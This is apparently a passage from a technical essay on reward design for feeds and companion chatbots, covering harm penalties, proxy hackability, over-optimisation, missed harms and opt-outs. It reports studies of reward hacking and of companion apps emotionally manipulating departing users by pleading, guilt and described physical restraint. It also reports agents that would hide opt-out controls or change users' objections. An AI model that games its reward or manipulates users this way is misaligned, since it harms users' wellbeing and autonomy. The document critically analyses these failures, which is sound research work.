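Suppose each clip in the feed lasts three minutes, so a session has 10 clips under A and 12 under B. Clipping lowers the reward for a harmless clip from 3 to 1 and raises the reward for a harmful clip from 3 − 400 = −397 to −1. A harmful clip therefore earns only 2 points less than a harmless one. A scores 10 − 0.04 = 9.96 and B scores 12 − 0.08 = 11.92. Raising λ to 4,000 would not change these scores, because a harmful clip earns −1 for any λ of 4 or more.

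Discounting shrinks the penalty for harm that is detected late. Suppose the agent is rewarded for minutes immediately, but the harm signal arrives 50 steps later. At γ = 0.99, the penalty keeps about 61% of its size, so a λ of 400 works like a λ of 242. Because that is below 300, the agent chooses B. At γ = 0.9, only about 0.5% of the penalty remains, and a λ of 400 works like a λ of 2. Engineers who can trace a report back to the clip that caused it can avoid this by recording the penalty at the step when the user saw the clip.

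### Signals that swamp each other

Developers often train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several replies to the same prompt, and the algorithm calculates each reply's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward from the reply's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation. The advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the reply. If there are several rewards, developers usually add them together before this calculation. *Decomposer* (2026), which describes a model that turns music into computer programs, warns that the rewards that vary most can then dominate, even if the developers gave the others substantial weights.

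Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose normalising each reward separately and adding the results. Suppose a companion chatbot writes four replies, the last of which is harmful, and λ is 5:

| Reply | Minutes | Sum of rewards | Minutes, normalised | Harm reward, normalised | Sum after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | −1.34 | 0.58 | −0.76 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | −0.45 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
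| 3 | 30 | 30 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 1.02 |
| 4 (harmful) | 40 | 35 | 1.34 | −1.73 | −0.39 |

If the developers add the rewards before normalising them, training encourages the harmful reply most. If they normalise each reward before adding them, it most encourages reply 3, the most engaging harmless reply.

Adding the rewards before normalising them also discards information. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail rewards, one for being engaging and one for being safe, and the model writes two replies. If one reply fails both tests, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one test or both, so GRPO reinforces an engaging and safe reply no more than one that is only engaging. With separate normalisation, passing both tests gives an advantage of 1.41.

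However, separate normalisation also cancels λ. Using λ = 50 in the table would make the harm reward and its standard deviation ten times as large, so the normalised figures would stay the same. Developers therefore have to apply their weights after normalising, and those weights no longer correspond to a number of minutes per unit of harm.

In *SafeCRS*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use this method to train chatbots that recommend films and games while respecting personal sensitivities, such as a phobia of needles. The model earns rewards for relevance, for safety and for listing exactly ten items. The relevance signal, rather than the safety signal, is at risk of being swamped here, because the model earns the relevance reward only when it names a title that people recommended in the original Reddit conversation, which rarely happens. The other two rewards give it feedback much more often.

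With a version of Llama 3.1 trained this way, 1.2% of the top five films violated the user's sensitivities, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5.2, which had no such training but found more of the titles people had recommended. Most of the reduction in Llama's violations came before reinforcement learning, when the researchers trained the model on lists with the unsafe films removed. That stage cut violations from 21.8% to 2.2%, and reinforcement learning then cut them to 1.2%.

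Hao and colleagues do not compare their method with a version that adds the rewards before normalising, so the contribution of separate normalisation is unclear. They also give relevance a weight of 30 and the other two rewards weights of 0.1 each, which suggests that normalising alone did not balance the signals.

### A penalty that cancels out

Some penalties leave behaviour unchanged however they are scaled. Chee and colleagues prove that in one simple model of a recommender, the best policy is the same for every value of the penalty weight λ.

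The platform in the model never recommends anything harmful. A user either clicks on one of its suggestions or looks elsewhere, where some of the content is harmful. For example, a video platform might ban clips promoting anorexia, but people can still find them on other sites.

Let r be the probability that a user who looks elsewhere picks something harmful. In the model, every item has a score for how much the user likes it, and r is the harmful items' share of the total score. The recommender maximises p(click) − λ × p(harm). Harm can occur only after the user has rejected the suggestions, so:

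1. p(harm) = r × (1 − p(click))
2. Substituting this into the objective gives p(click) − λr × (1 − p(click))
3. Multiplying out gives p(click) − λr + λr × p(click)
4. Collecting the terms gives **(1 + λr) × p(click) − λr**

If the user's tastes are fixed, r is a constant. The final λr lowers every policy's score by the same amount, and 1 + λr multiplies every policy's click probability by the same positive number. The policy with the most clicks therefore scores highest whether λ is 0 or 1,000. The recommender gets the most clicks by showing the items the user likes best, provided that a better-liked set of suggestions never makes a click less likely.

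Suppose r is 0.2 and the platform can choose between a policy with an 80% chance of a click and one with a 60% chance:

| λ | Score with 80% clicks | Score with 60% clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 100 | −3.2 | −7.4 |

The scores fall and the gap between them grows, but the choice never changes.

If tastes are fixed, this does no damage, because keeping people on the platform is also the best way to keep them away from the harmful material. It could do damage if tastes change while the recommender treats them as fixed. The theorem also holds only if the platform never recommends anything harmful. Under policies A and B, the feed itself shows the harmful clips, so λ does affect the choice.

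### When tastes drift

Chee and colleagues then add preference dynamics, meaning that a user's tastes change with what the user is shown. They represent tastes as a list of numbers that moves towards whatever the user consumes, while the user's original tastes pull it part of the way back. In their experiments, the rule for a harmless item is:

**new taste = 0.15 × original taste + 0.5 × item + 0.35 × current taste**

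Take a single number that starts at 0, and a user who keeps watching items located at 1. The user's taste moves to 0.5, then to 0.675, and eventually settles at about 0.77. (The full model averages over the items the user might choose at each step.)

The recommendations now affect r, so λ no longer cancels. Suppose the platform can recommend clips about dieting, which the user clicks 82% of the time, or clips about cooking, which the user clicks 80% of the time. The dieting clips pull the user's tastes towards pro-anorexia material. Once tastes have settled, half of what this user picks elsewhere is harmful, compared with 1% for a user who gets the cooking clips. If the click rates stay the same, the scores at λ = 100 are:

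- dieting: 0.82 − 100 × 0.18 × 0.5 = −8.18
- cooking: 0.80 − 100 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.60

Cooking is the better choice whenever λ is above about 0.23.

A standard method called alternating optimisation would still choose dieting. It finds the best recommendations for fixed tastes, then works out where tastes will settle under those recommendations, and repeats the two steps. In the first step λ cancels as before, so the method picks the dieting clips because they get more clicks. The second step does not use λ. The user comes to like dieting clips even more, so the next round makes the same choice and the procedure stops, with the same result at any λ. Chee and colleagues use a similar example to prove that the loss from this method can be arbitrarily large.

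Their alternative is a gradient method that considers recommendations and tastes jointly. For each small change in the recommendations, it calculates:

**change in objective = change with tastes held fixed + change due to the shift in tastes**

Replacing some dieting clips with cooking clips loses a few clicks, which the first term counts. It also lowers r, which reduces harm, and the second term counts that reduction multiplied by λ. Alternating optimisation leaves out the second term. The gradient method can still get stuck on a policy that no small change improves, so the researchers started it from several policies and kept the best result.

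### The film experiment

Chee and colleagues compared the methods using film ratings from MovieLens. For each of five genres, they took 100 popular films and 100 users. They counted a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" for sex, violence, profanity, drugs or frightening scenes. They then simulated each user's choices, with one recommendation at a time and λ set to 100. These are the Sci-Fi results after tastes had settled:

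| Method | Probability of a click | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Joint gradient method | 0.812 | 0.037 |
| Alternating optimisation | 0.742 | 0.055 |
| Best policy for the original tastes | 0.749 | 0.054 |
| Random recommendations | 0.385 | 0.129 |

The gradient method led to about a third less harm than alternating optimisation and got more clicks. It recommended films that users would grow to like and that had little in common with the harmful ones. For fantasy films, however, both methods had the same probability of harm, 0.034, and alternating optimisation got slightly more clicks.

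The users were simulated, and the gradient method used the exact rule that their tastes followed. A real platform would have to estimate both the tastes and the rule. By default, harmful films also shifted users' tastes only half as strongly as harmless ones. When the researchers made harmful films more attractive, the gradient method lost its advantage over alternating optimisation. This is a serious limitation because a platform would most need the method when harmful content is attractive. The definition of harm is also crude because it includes severe profanity in films, which will not hurt most adults.

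People may not drift in this way. The users in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) click less often once their opinions have moved too far from where they began. If a user's click probability halves at each step beyond that point, it falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.2. A platform that maximises clicks over a long enough period then has a reason to limit drift, even without a harm penalty. But this protects only people who notice the change and object to it.

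### Delayed harm and fading penalties

A penalty can also work for a while and then weaken, because a self-adjusting penalty weight λ falls whenever measured harm is below the limit. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats this as useful, because a lower λ gives the agent more room to explore. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the agent will break the limit if λ reacts too slowly. Engineers can make λ respond to how fast harm is changing as well as to its level, but that does not help if the harm measurements arrive late.

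Suppose the limit is 0.03 harmful exposures per session, λ starts at 400, and the feed follows policy A. Harm is below the limit, so λ falls by 10% a week. After three weeks it is about 292, below the break-even value of 300, and the feed switches to B. If reports of harm take eight weeks to arrive, λ keeps falling until week 11, when it is about 126. By then, users have had eight weeks of harm at twice the earlier rate. λ then rises until the feed returns to A, and the cycle can repeat.

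Prakul Hiremath's *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (April 2026) proposes a test for this kind of relapse. The test uses simulated networks in which a post spreads from node to node, as it might among users. Part of each network is a sensitive community, where harm produces a signal 50 steps later. The post circulates for 500 steps, disappears for 200, and returns for another 500 under the same visible conditions. Hiremath clears the agent's memory before the second run and keeps the policy frozen throughout.

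The re-amplification score is the post's peak reach in the second run divided by its peak reach in the first. A score of 1 means that the post spread as widely as before. These are the results on networks of 250 nodes, with the return measured against an agent that had no penalty:

| Method | Re-amplification | Return in the second run |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.08 | 100% |
| Penalty for delayed harm | 1.01 | 96% |
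| Penalty, with harm records visible to the agent | 0.98 | 96% |
| Filter on risky actions | 0.78 | 82% |
| Harm records that limit spreading (RAPO) | 0.33 | 82% |
| RAPO, with the limits off in the second run | 0.91 | 82% |

Hiremath's method, RAPO, keeps a lasting record of harm in each area of the network and makes posts less likely to spread into areas with a bad record. Suppose a post has a 40% chance of moving into a harmful area. If that area has a harm record of 0.5 and the others have none, the weight of 2 used in the tests multiplies the odds by e⁻¹, or about 0.37, which lowers the chance to about 20%. Most of the benefit disappeared when Hiremath switched these limits off for the second run, so the limits were probably responsible for it.

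The scores near 1 are weaker evidence against penalties than they appear. Hiremath proves that if the policy is frozen, its memory is empty and the platform responds as before, the second run must match the first on average. An agent that had learned to keep the post out of the sensitive community would also score about 1, because the post would spread little in both runs. A real feed would also normally keep learning between the two runs.

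The agent that could see the harm records provides a fairer test. Those records survived the reset, so the agent could have acted more cautiously the second time, yet it still scored 0.98. However, it could only choose an aggressive, moderate or conservative launch for the post, so it may have had no good way to avoid the sensitive community.

Because the records last, mistakes in them last too, so if the harm signal identifies the wrong community, RAPO will keep restricting posts there. A version with slowly fading records scored 0.38, so it seems possible to let restrictions ease somewhat and still provide protection. These results all come from simulated networks, and nobody has shown that RAPO works on a real platform.

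### Checking whether λ matters

Developers can catch many of these failures by training the agent at several values of λ, including zero, and comparing the resulting policies. For a ranker that scores items one at a time, they can instead re-sort the same candidates at each value and see which items move. They need to compare what the agent shows and how much harm follows, because the reward can be misleading. In the example with 80% clicks, the score fell from 0.8 to −3.2 as λ rose, although the policy had not changed.

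The penalty values also need to cover a wide range. With the weekly scoring error, the agent chooses B at 0, 400 and 1,000. A sweep up to 3,000 would show the switch to A at 2,100 instead of 300, and that factor of seven would point to the seven sessions. With clipped rewards, the agent would choose B at every value.

The useful range of λ also varies between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed values from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated environments. The largest λ up to which the agent kept more than 75% of the return it earned with no penalty was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two. A weight copied from another product could therefore easily be too weak to matter, or so strong that the agent does little of its job.

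Even a large change in a weight may have little effect. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with one reward for correct answers and another for keeping answers short. Halving the weight on short answers barely changed how many answers ran too long on a set of competition problems. The number clearly rose only when they cut the weight to a quarter. They think this happened because writing short answers is much easier to learn than solving the problems.

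Changing the form of the reward worked better. Liu and colleagues gave the reward for brevity only to correct answers, and lowering its weight then steadily increased the number of long answers, as intended. A feed's reward could similarly count only minutes from sessions with no harmful exposures, although their experiments did not involve feeds.

The safety weight in SafeCRS does seem to affect behaviour. When Hao and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 2, violations in the top ten films fell from 1.10% to 0.60%, while the share of recommended titles that the model found fell only from 11.2% to 11.0%. (These weights are larger than the 0.1 they report using elsewhere in the paper.)

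Chee and colleagues also varied λ in their film experiment. Clicks and harm stayed roughly stable as λ rose, and the gradient method did better on harm when λ was zero, which changes how their main finding should be read. The researchers suggest that the search may have missed the best policies, or that harm was so rare compared with clicks that the method mainly improved clicks. The second explanation is hard to accept at λ = 100, where the penalty in the Sci-Fi test was 3.7 and the click term only 0.8.

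The gradient method's lead in the overall objective grew with λ, but it would have grown even if no recommendation had changed, because a larger λ gives more weight to the same difference in harm. The method's advantage therefore seems to have come mostly from allowing for drift in users' tastes, not from the penalty. A recommender that predicted this drift but maximised only clicks might have protected these simulated users just as well.

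## Harms the penalty does not detect

A harm count relies on classifiers and user reports, which miss some harmful items. These items escape the penalty, and the most engaging of them rise to the top of the ranking, so a count of the misses would understate their effect.

### How ranking selects the missed items

Suppose a feed has 1,000 candidate items, of which 100 are harmful. A harmful item adds 10 minutes of use and a benign one adds 6. The classifier flags 60 of the harmful items (a recall of 60%) and none of the benign ones. The reward function subtracts 20 minutes for each flagged item.

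| Items | Number | Minutes | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, missed | 40 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Benign | 900 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Harmful, caught | 60 | 10 | 20 | −10 |

With the penalty, the top 40 places all go to harmful items that the classifier does not flag. Without it, a feed of 40 items would be just as harmful, but the classifier would flag about 24 of them, so the company's figures would look much worse.

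Raising the penalty from 20 to 2,000 would only push the caught items further down. Better recall does help, but not at first:

| Recall | Harmful items missed | Harmful items in the top 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 40 |
| 60% | 40 | 40 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 1 | 1 |

The example depends on harmful items being more engaging than benign ones. If harmful items earned 5 minutes each, the ones the classifier missed would rank below all 900 benign items. Real scores overlap, so a real feed would show more of a mixture of the two. The danger is greatest for material that holds attention and that the classifier labels as benign.

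### Leaving out part of what matters

Some harms, such as lost sleep, have no term in the formula. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that such omissions can be extremely harmful. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the agent's reward covers only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so raising one indefinitely means lowering another.

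One of their examples is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The agent's reward covers only the first two. Suppose the feed starts out chronological, with the values in the first row, and no attribute can fall below zero:

| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Wellbeing | Reward | Utility |
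|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The agent helps the person at first, so a company that checked partway through would conclude that the reward was working. After that, every increase in reward does the person more harm than good.

The loss here is modest because nothing can fall below zero. The theorem allows for unlimited loss, but it assumes that the reward stays fixed, that the agent keeps going until it approaches the highest possible reward, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall very far. It also assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, which is usually the case when each further gain is worth less or takes more resources.

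A harm penalty adds one attribute to the reward function and leaves the others unprotected. But the theorem does not show that any real feed is close to the point where utility starts to fall. A ranker that sorts today's posts may never get near the maximum, and some things people value, such as well-made videos, may increase along with engagement.

Rewarding a means to an end can also keep an agent from pursuing the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which reaching the goal earns a large reward followed by a long wait. If the reward function also gives a twentieth of that reward for each step spent at an intermediate stage, the agent maximises its reward by staying there forever. A dating app rewarded for minutes of use has a similar incentive to keep people searching, since they have to use it to meet someone but may stop once they have.

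### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Policies A and B from the earlier examples can be such a pair. If the true λ is 400, A scores 22 and B scores 20. A classifier with 60% recall would detect only 0.012 of the 0.02 harmful exposures per session under A, and 0.024 of the 0.04 under B, so B would score higher, with 26.4 against 25.2 for A.

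The company could correct this by raising λ to about 667, because the classifier misses the same share of harm under both policies. If the classifier missed all of B's harm, B would score 36 minutes at any λ, and A could score at most 30.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose from all policies, including those that act partly at random, almost every proxy is hackable. The only exceptions are a constant proxy and one that ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. The example helps explain why. At 60% recall, a λ of 400 works like a λ of 240, so any change that adds between 240 and 400 minutes per extra exposure raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. An agent with enough freedom can find such a change.

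A company that chooses from a short list of tested versions is in a better position. For any finite list, some proxy that is simpler than the true reward, or at least different from it, is safe to maximise. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a technical condition that the original theorem lacked. The company's own proxy may still be unsafe.

An engagement objective is almost certainly hackable, but so are most useful proxies. The definition of hackability includes tiny disagreements between the proxy and the true reward, even over policies that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

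### Over-optimisation

Experiments on language models give a better idea of how the damage develops. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and optimised language models against imperfect copies of it. The gold model's score for their outputs rose at first, then levelled off and fell as optimisation continued.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how far additional data postpones the fall. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers. A language model then wrote up to 8,192 answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest proxy score. The best gold score they could reach rose roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises that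 square root by only about 40%.

Picking the best of 8,192 answers is similar to picking posts from a pool of a few thousand. A harm classifier trained on a limited number of human labels could plausibly face the same kind of ceiling, though Aouad and colleagues did not study feeds. Their result is less relevant to the engagement term, because platforms have vast numbers of clicks. More clicks only improve the estimate of engagement, which may still be the wrong target.

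A common safeguard is to limit how far the trained policy moves from the original one, as measured by KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether this works depends on the errors in the proxy reward. If very large errors are extremely rare and the errors are unrelated to true quality, weakening the limit can bring unlimited gains in quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge ones are more common, a policy can stay close to the original and still earn an enormous reward without improving true quality. For example, if the proxy overvalues one reply in 10,000 by 100,000 points, the average reward rises by 10 points, even if every other reply stays the same.

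Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found no clear sign of heavy tails. They did not test engagement, where a few extremely long sessions could produce heavy tails. They also doubt that errors are unrelated to quality in practice. In the feed of 1,000 items, errors are clearly related to quality, because the score is wrong only for harmful items.

### Harm that no single item shows

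Like the filters described earlier, a classifier can judge every item correctly and still miss harm that builds up over a sequence. Suppose it flags clips with a risk score above 0.5, a type of bleak clip scores 0.3, and a person who sees n of these clips in a week suffers n²/100 units of harm. If 84 people see one each, the total harm is 0.84. If one person sees all 84, it is about 71. The penalty is zero in both cases. A penalty proportional to each clip's risk would also be the same in both cases.

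*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety research has neglected "affective" harms, which arise because people have emotional lives. Growing dependence on a chatbot is one example. Some of these harms come from a single bad reply, but others build up over a conversation or over months without any reply that a moderator would remove. Human raters who help train chatbots usually score individual replies, so the reward doesn't account for the slower harms.

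User reports may also miss harms that the penalty does not detect. Ifländer and colleagues suggest that long exposure can change people's emotional reactions so gradually that the new reactions feel like their own. They think developers still lack the measures needed to train against this. Their paper is a conceptual argument and does not estimate how common such harm is.

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017 from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression. At the inquest in September 2022, the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that online material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". *Molly Russell's family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022), published by the family's solicitors, Leigh Day, quotes the conclusion at length. Walker found that the platforms' algorithms had in some circumstances led to "binge periods" of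 images, videos and text, some of which Molly had not requested.

In the last six months of her life, Molly saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts, according to The Independent's *Molly Russell*. 2,100 of them, between 11 and 12 a day, concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Pinterest sent her emails with titles such as "10 depression pins you might like", which suggests that its software treated depression like any other interest.

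Elizabeth Lagone, Meta's head of health and wellbeing, told the inquest that the vast majority of the posts Molly had viewed were safe. She conceded that two of those shown in court had broken Instagram's rules. The expert child psychiatrist disagreed that the material was safe and said it would have made Molly feel more hopeless. A penalty based on Instagram's rules would have subtracted nothing for posts that complied with them, however many Molly saw.

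An inquest examines one death, so it cannot measure the average effect of a ranking. It is also unclear how much of the material the algorithms supplied. Campaign Asia reports police evidence that Instagram had recommended 476 accounts to Molly, of which 34 had sad or depressive content. But Walker listed the role of algorithms among six concerns in a later report to the government and the platforms, summarised in *UK Coroner orders major online platform* (Wilkins, 2022).

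Averages can also hide harm to a small group. During the 2023–2024 school year, Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers about Instagram and then sampled by hand what they had seen over three months. Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens* reports the results, which Reuters obtained. For the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using the app, 10.5% of the posts they saw dwelt on bodies or disordered eating, compared with 3.3% for the others. If everyone saw the same number of posts, the overall average would be 4.7%, less than half the figure for the vulnerable group.

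Meta's researchers stressed that they could not tell whether such posts made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers sought them out. Averages can hide more harm when an agent can tell users apart. Researchers have trained chatbots that learn to manipulate only the 2% of users who are susceptible.

### Better detection

Improving the classifier is worthwhile, but ranking keeps selecting the harms that the classifier still misses. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), combining a better reward with a larger model worked best but still left a hacking rate of 11.9%.

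Companies can also look for harmful items that the classifier missed at the top of the feed, where the ranking puts them. In the feed of 1,000 items, the top 40 are all misses, whereas a random sample of 40 would be expected to contain four harmful items, only one or two of which the classifier had missed. Meta's study is good evidence for checking what people actually see. The company's existing tools failed to detect 98.5% of the sensitive content that the researchers found. Meta had built those tools to catch rule violations, and most of this content broke no rule, so the audit revealed a harm that the signal had never covered.

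Another approach is to increase the penalty when the classifier is unsure. Suppose three classifiers put an item's chance of being harmful at 2%, 3% and 40%. With a penalty of 20, using the average of 15% gives a 10-minute item a score of 7, which still beats a benign item's 6. Using the highest estimate lowers its score to 2. This approach fails if all three classifiers miss the same harm. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which cautious scoring or groups of reward models reduced over-optimisation, but one of those studies found that using a group did not eliminate reward hacking. None of this evidence comes from a deployed feed.

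Some harms depend on the viewer, so a safety check may need to take account of who is watching. *SafeScreen* (Zhao, Gadiputi and Yuan, 2026) describes a system that turns a person's known sensitivities into questions about each video, such as whether it contains sudden loud noises. The system checks three to five candidates one at a time and shows the first that passes. In a test with 30 invented profiles of people with dementia, its choices differed from YouTube's ranking in 80–93% of cases, and its safety checks scored 4.26 out of 5 for coverage. By default, it examines only the first five minutes of a video, and nobody has shown that it protects real patients.

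### Limiting optimisation

SafeScreen has another advantage, which is that it stops at an acceptable video instead of searching for the highest score. Skalse and colleagues mention a more general version of this idea, the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring share of the options. In the feed of 1,000 items, 940 escape the penalty. These are the average results of picking from different shares of them, with the true score subtracting 20 for every harmful item:

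| Pick at random from | Harmful | Minutes | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 40 | 100% | 10.0 | −10.0 |
| The top 188 (20%) | 21% | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| All 940 | 4% | 6.2 | 5.3 |

A random choice does best here only because all the benign items are equally good. In a real feed, some are much better than others, so giving up on ranking would also have a downside. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, in its model, the right limit on an agent's capabilities both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. That limit is hard to find when the harm is, by definition, something the company does not measure. Capping how many minutes of a session count towards the reward is simpler, and it would remove the heavy tail that worries Kwa and colleagues.

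Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the reward as conditions change. In their four-attribute example, the company would reward revenue and quality until all four attributes reached 5, then stop or change the reward. They prove that regular updates can guarantee improvement if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. A company that adjusts its feed weekly would not meet the second condition for a harm that takes months to appear.

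## Opt-outs, and agents that influence the user

Users can reveal a harm that the classifier misses by opting out, whether they press "not interested", mute an account, end a conversation or delete the app. A reward function can subtract μ for each opt-out, much as X's formula does for predicted mutes and blocks. But users who are harmed will opt out only if they notice the harm, object to it, know how to opt out and think it worth the effort.

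An agent can therefore reduce opt-outs by serving people better, by making it harder or more awkward to refuse, or by changing people so that they no longer object. Suppose a feed harms 100 of its 1,000 users:

| | Users harmed | Users who object | Users who opt out |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| After better content | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| After a harder exit | 100 | 80 | 20 |
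| After users' standards shift | 100 | 40 | 20 |

Each change halves the opt-out penalty, but only better content reduces the harm.

### The motive an agent already has

Without μ, nothing in a one-step ranker's reward discourages it from driving a user away. An agent that plans ahead is different. Suppose someone uses a companion chatbot for 30 minutes a day and would otherwise stay indefinitely. If γ is 0.99 per day, the use from tomorrow onwards is worth:

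**0.99 × 30 / (1 − 0.99) = 2,970 minutes**

The agent loses all of this if the user deletes the account, even when μ is zero. Setting μ at 60 minutes raises the loss by only 2%. A tactic that cut the chance of deletion by one percentage point would already be worth about 30 minutes to the agent.

This motive helps users when the agent keeps them by treating them well. But a larger penalty μ strengthens the motive whatever method the agent uses, so it also makes obstruction more worthwhile. At a μ of 3,000, the same tactic would be worth about 60 minutes.

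### Saying goodbye to a companion chatbot

People often tell a companion chatbot that they are leaving, which gives it a chance to delay them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found explicit goodbyes in 12% to 23% of conversations in three collections, and in more than half of some very long ones.

They then tested six popular companion apps. A language model played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies met their definition of emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced none. The most common tactic was suggesting the user was leaving too soon. Other replies hinted at something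 worth staying for, pleaded with the user, or described grabbing the user's arm.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

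| Reply to the goodbye | Further time (seconds) | Further messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise at leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea not to leave | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The hint kept people longest and did not raise their intention to quit. A penalty on closed accounts might therefore discourage the pleading and the restraint, but probably not the hint.

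Curiosity and anger helped explain why people stayed, but enjoyment did not. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave. An engagement measure would count their objections as extra messages.

The effects are small in absolute terms. The paper's headline figure is an increase of up to 14 times, but the neutral reply led to almost no further conversation, and the hint added only 82 seconds. Participants were paid to talk to an unfamiliar chatbot once, and nobody measured whether they would have come back. The audit also can't show why the apps produced these replies. The cause could have been training on engagement, an operator's instructions or a character written to be clingy.

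### Does "not interested" work?

Users who want to stay on a platform but see less of a topic need a control that works. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested TikTok's "Not Interested" option with automated accounts on simulated Android phones. The researchers trained an account to like a topic, then copied its viewing history to new accounts. Because the copies started with the same history, later differences between their feeds could be attributed to what each account did next, apart from some randomness.

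In a test with cooking videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos shown to accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that watched each one and then marked it "Not Interested". The last figure was not significantly different from that of an account with no history, so the "Not Interested" option overcame the positive signal from watching.

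The team then ran five trials each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. Marking videos "Not Interested" worked better than skipping them in 10 of the 15 trials, and the two worked about equally well in the rest. Some accounts then stopped refusing the topic and watched it again. Compared with accounts that kept refusing, they received significantly more of it in 11 trials if they had been skipping videos, and in 5 if they had been using "Not Interested".

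Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, though a feed should arguably respond when someone regains an interest. That response is a problem for a person trying to give up betting, because a moment of weakness can bring the videos back. The feed cannot tell this person from someone who has changed their mind.

The automated accounts were also more persistent than most people would be. They marked every relevant video their classifier identified, while a real user has to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video to find the option. Many TikTok users say the option does not work, and the researchers note that a measurable reduction may still fall short of what people expect. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) notes that researchers did not know how many YouTube users were aware of such controls. A low count of opt-outs could therefore mean that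 people are content or that they have never found the button, and if a company penalises its recommender for each press, hiding the button improves the recommender's score.

### Who is missing from the count

Opt-outs also change whose harm the company can measure. Suppose a feed causes 10 units of harm a week to each of 50 users and 1 unit to each of the other 950. The average is 1.45. If the 50 leave, the average falls to 1, although the feed is no better for anyone who remains. In an A/B test, a company can reduce this survivorship bias by following everyone it assigned to each version, including people who leave, but it will rarely know how the people who left are doing.

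Compulsive users create the opposite problem, because they stay and may never object. In the Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, De Freitas described research in which people felt less lonely after talking to a caring chatbot, with the loneliest benefiting most. The relief was temporary, but people could get it again the next day. He thought this was worth celebrating. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, replied that this kind of relief suggests the technology is addictive.

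Temporary relief doesn't have to mean dependence, since a meal also relieves hunger only for a while. But the person returns every day whether the chatbot is comforting them or keeping them dependent, so the opt-out penalty is zero in both cases.

### User tampering

An agent can also make opt-outs rarer by changing what people object to. Kasirzadeh and Evans analyse a closely related strategy, changing people's opinions to get more clicks, with a causal diagram in which arrows show what can affect what. Two of its paths lead from a recommendation to a reward:

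- recommendation → user's response → reward
- recommendation → user's opinions → later response → later reward

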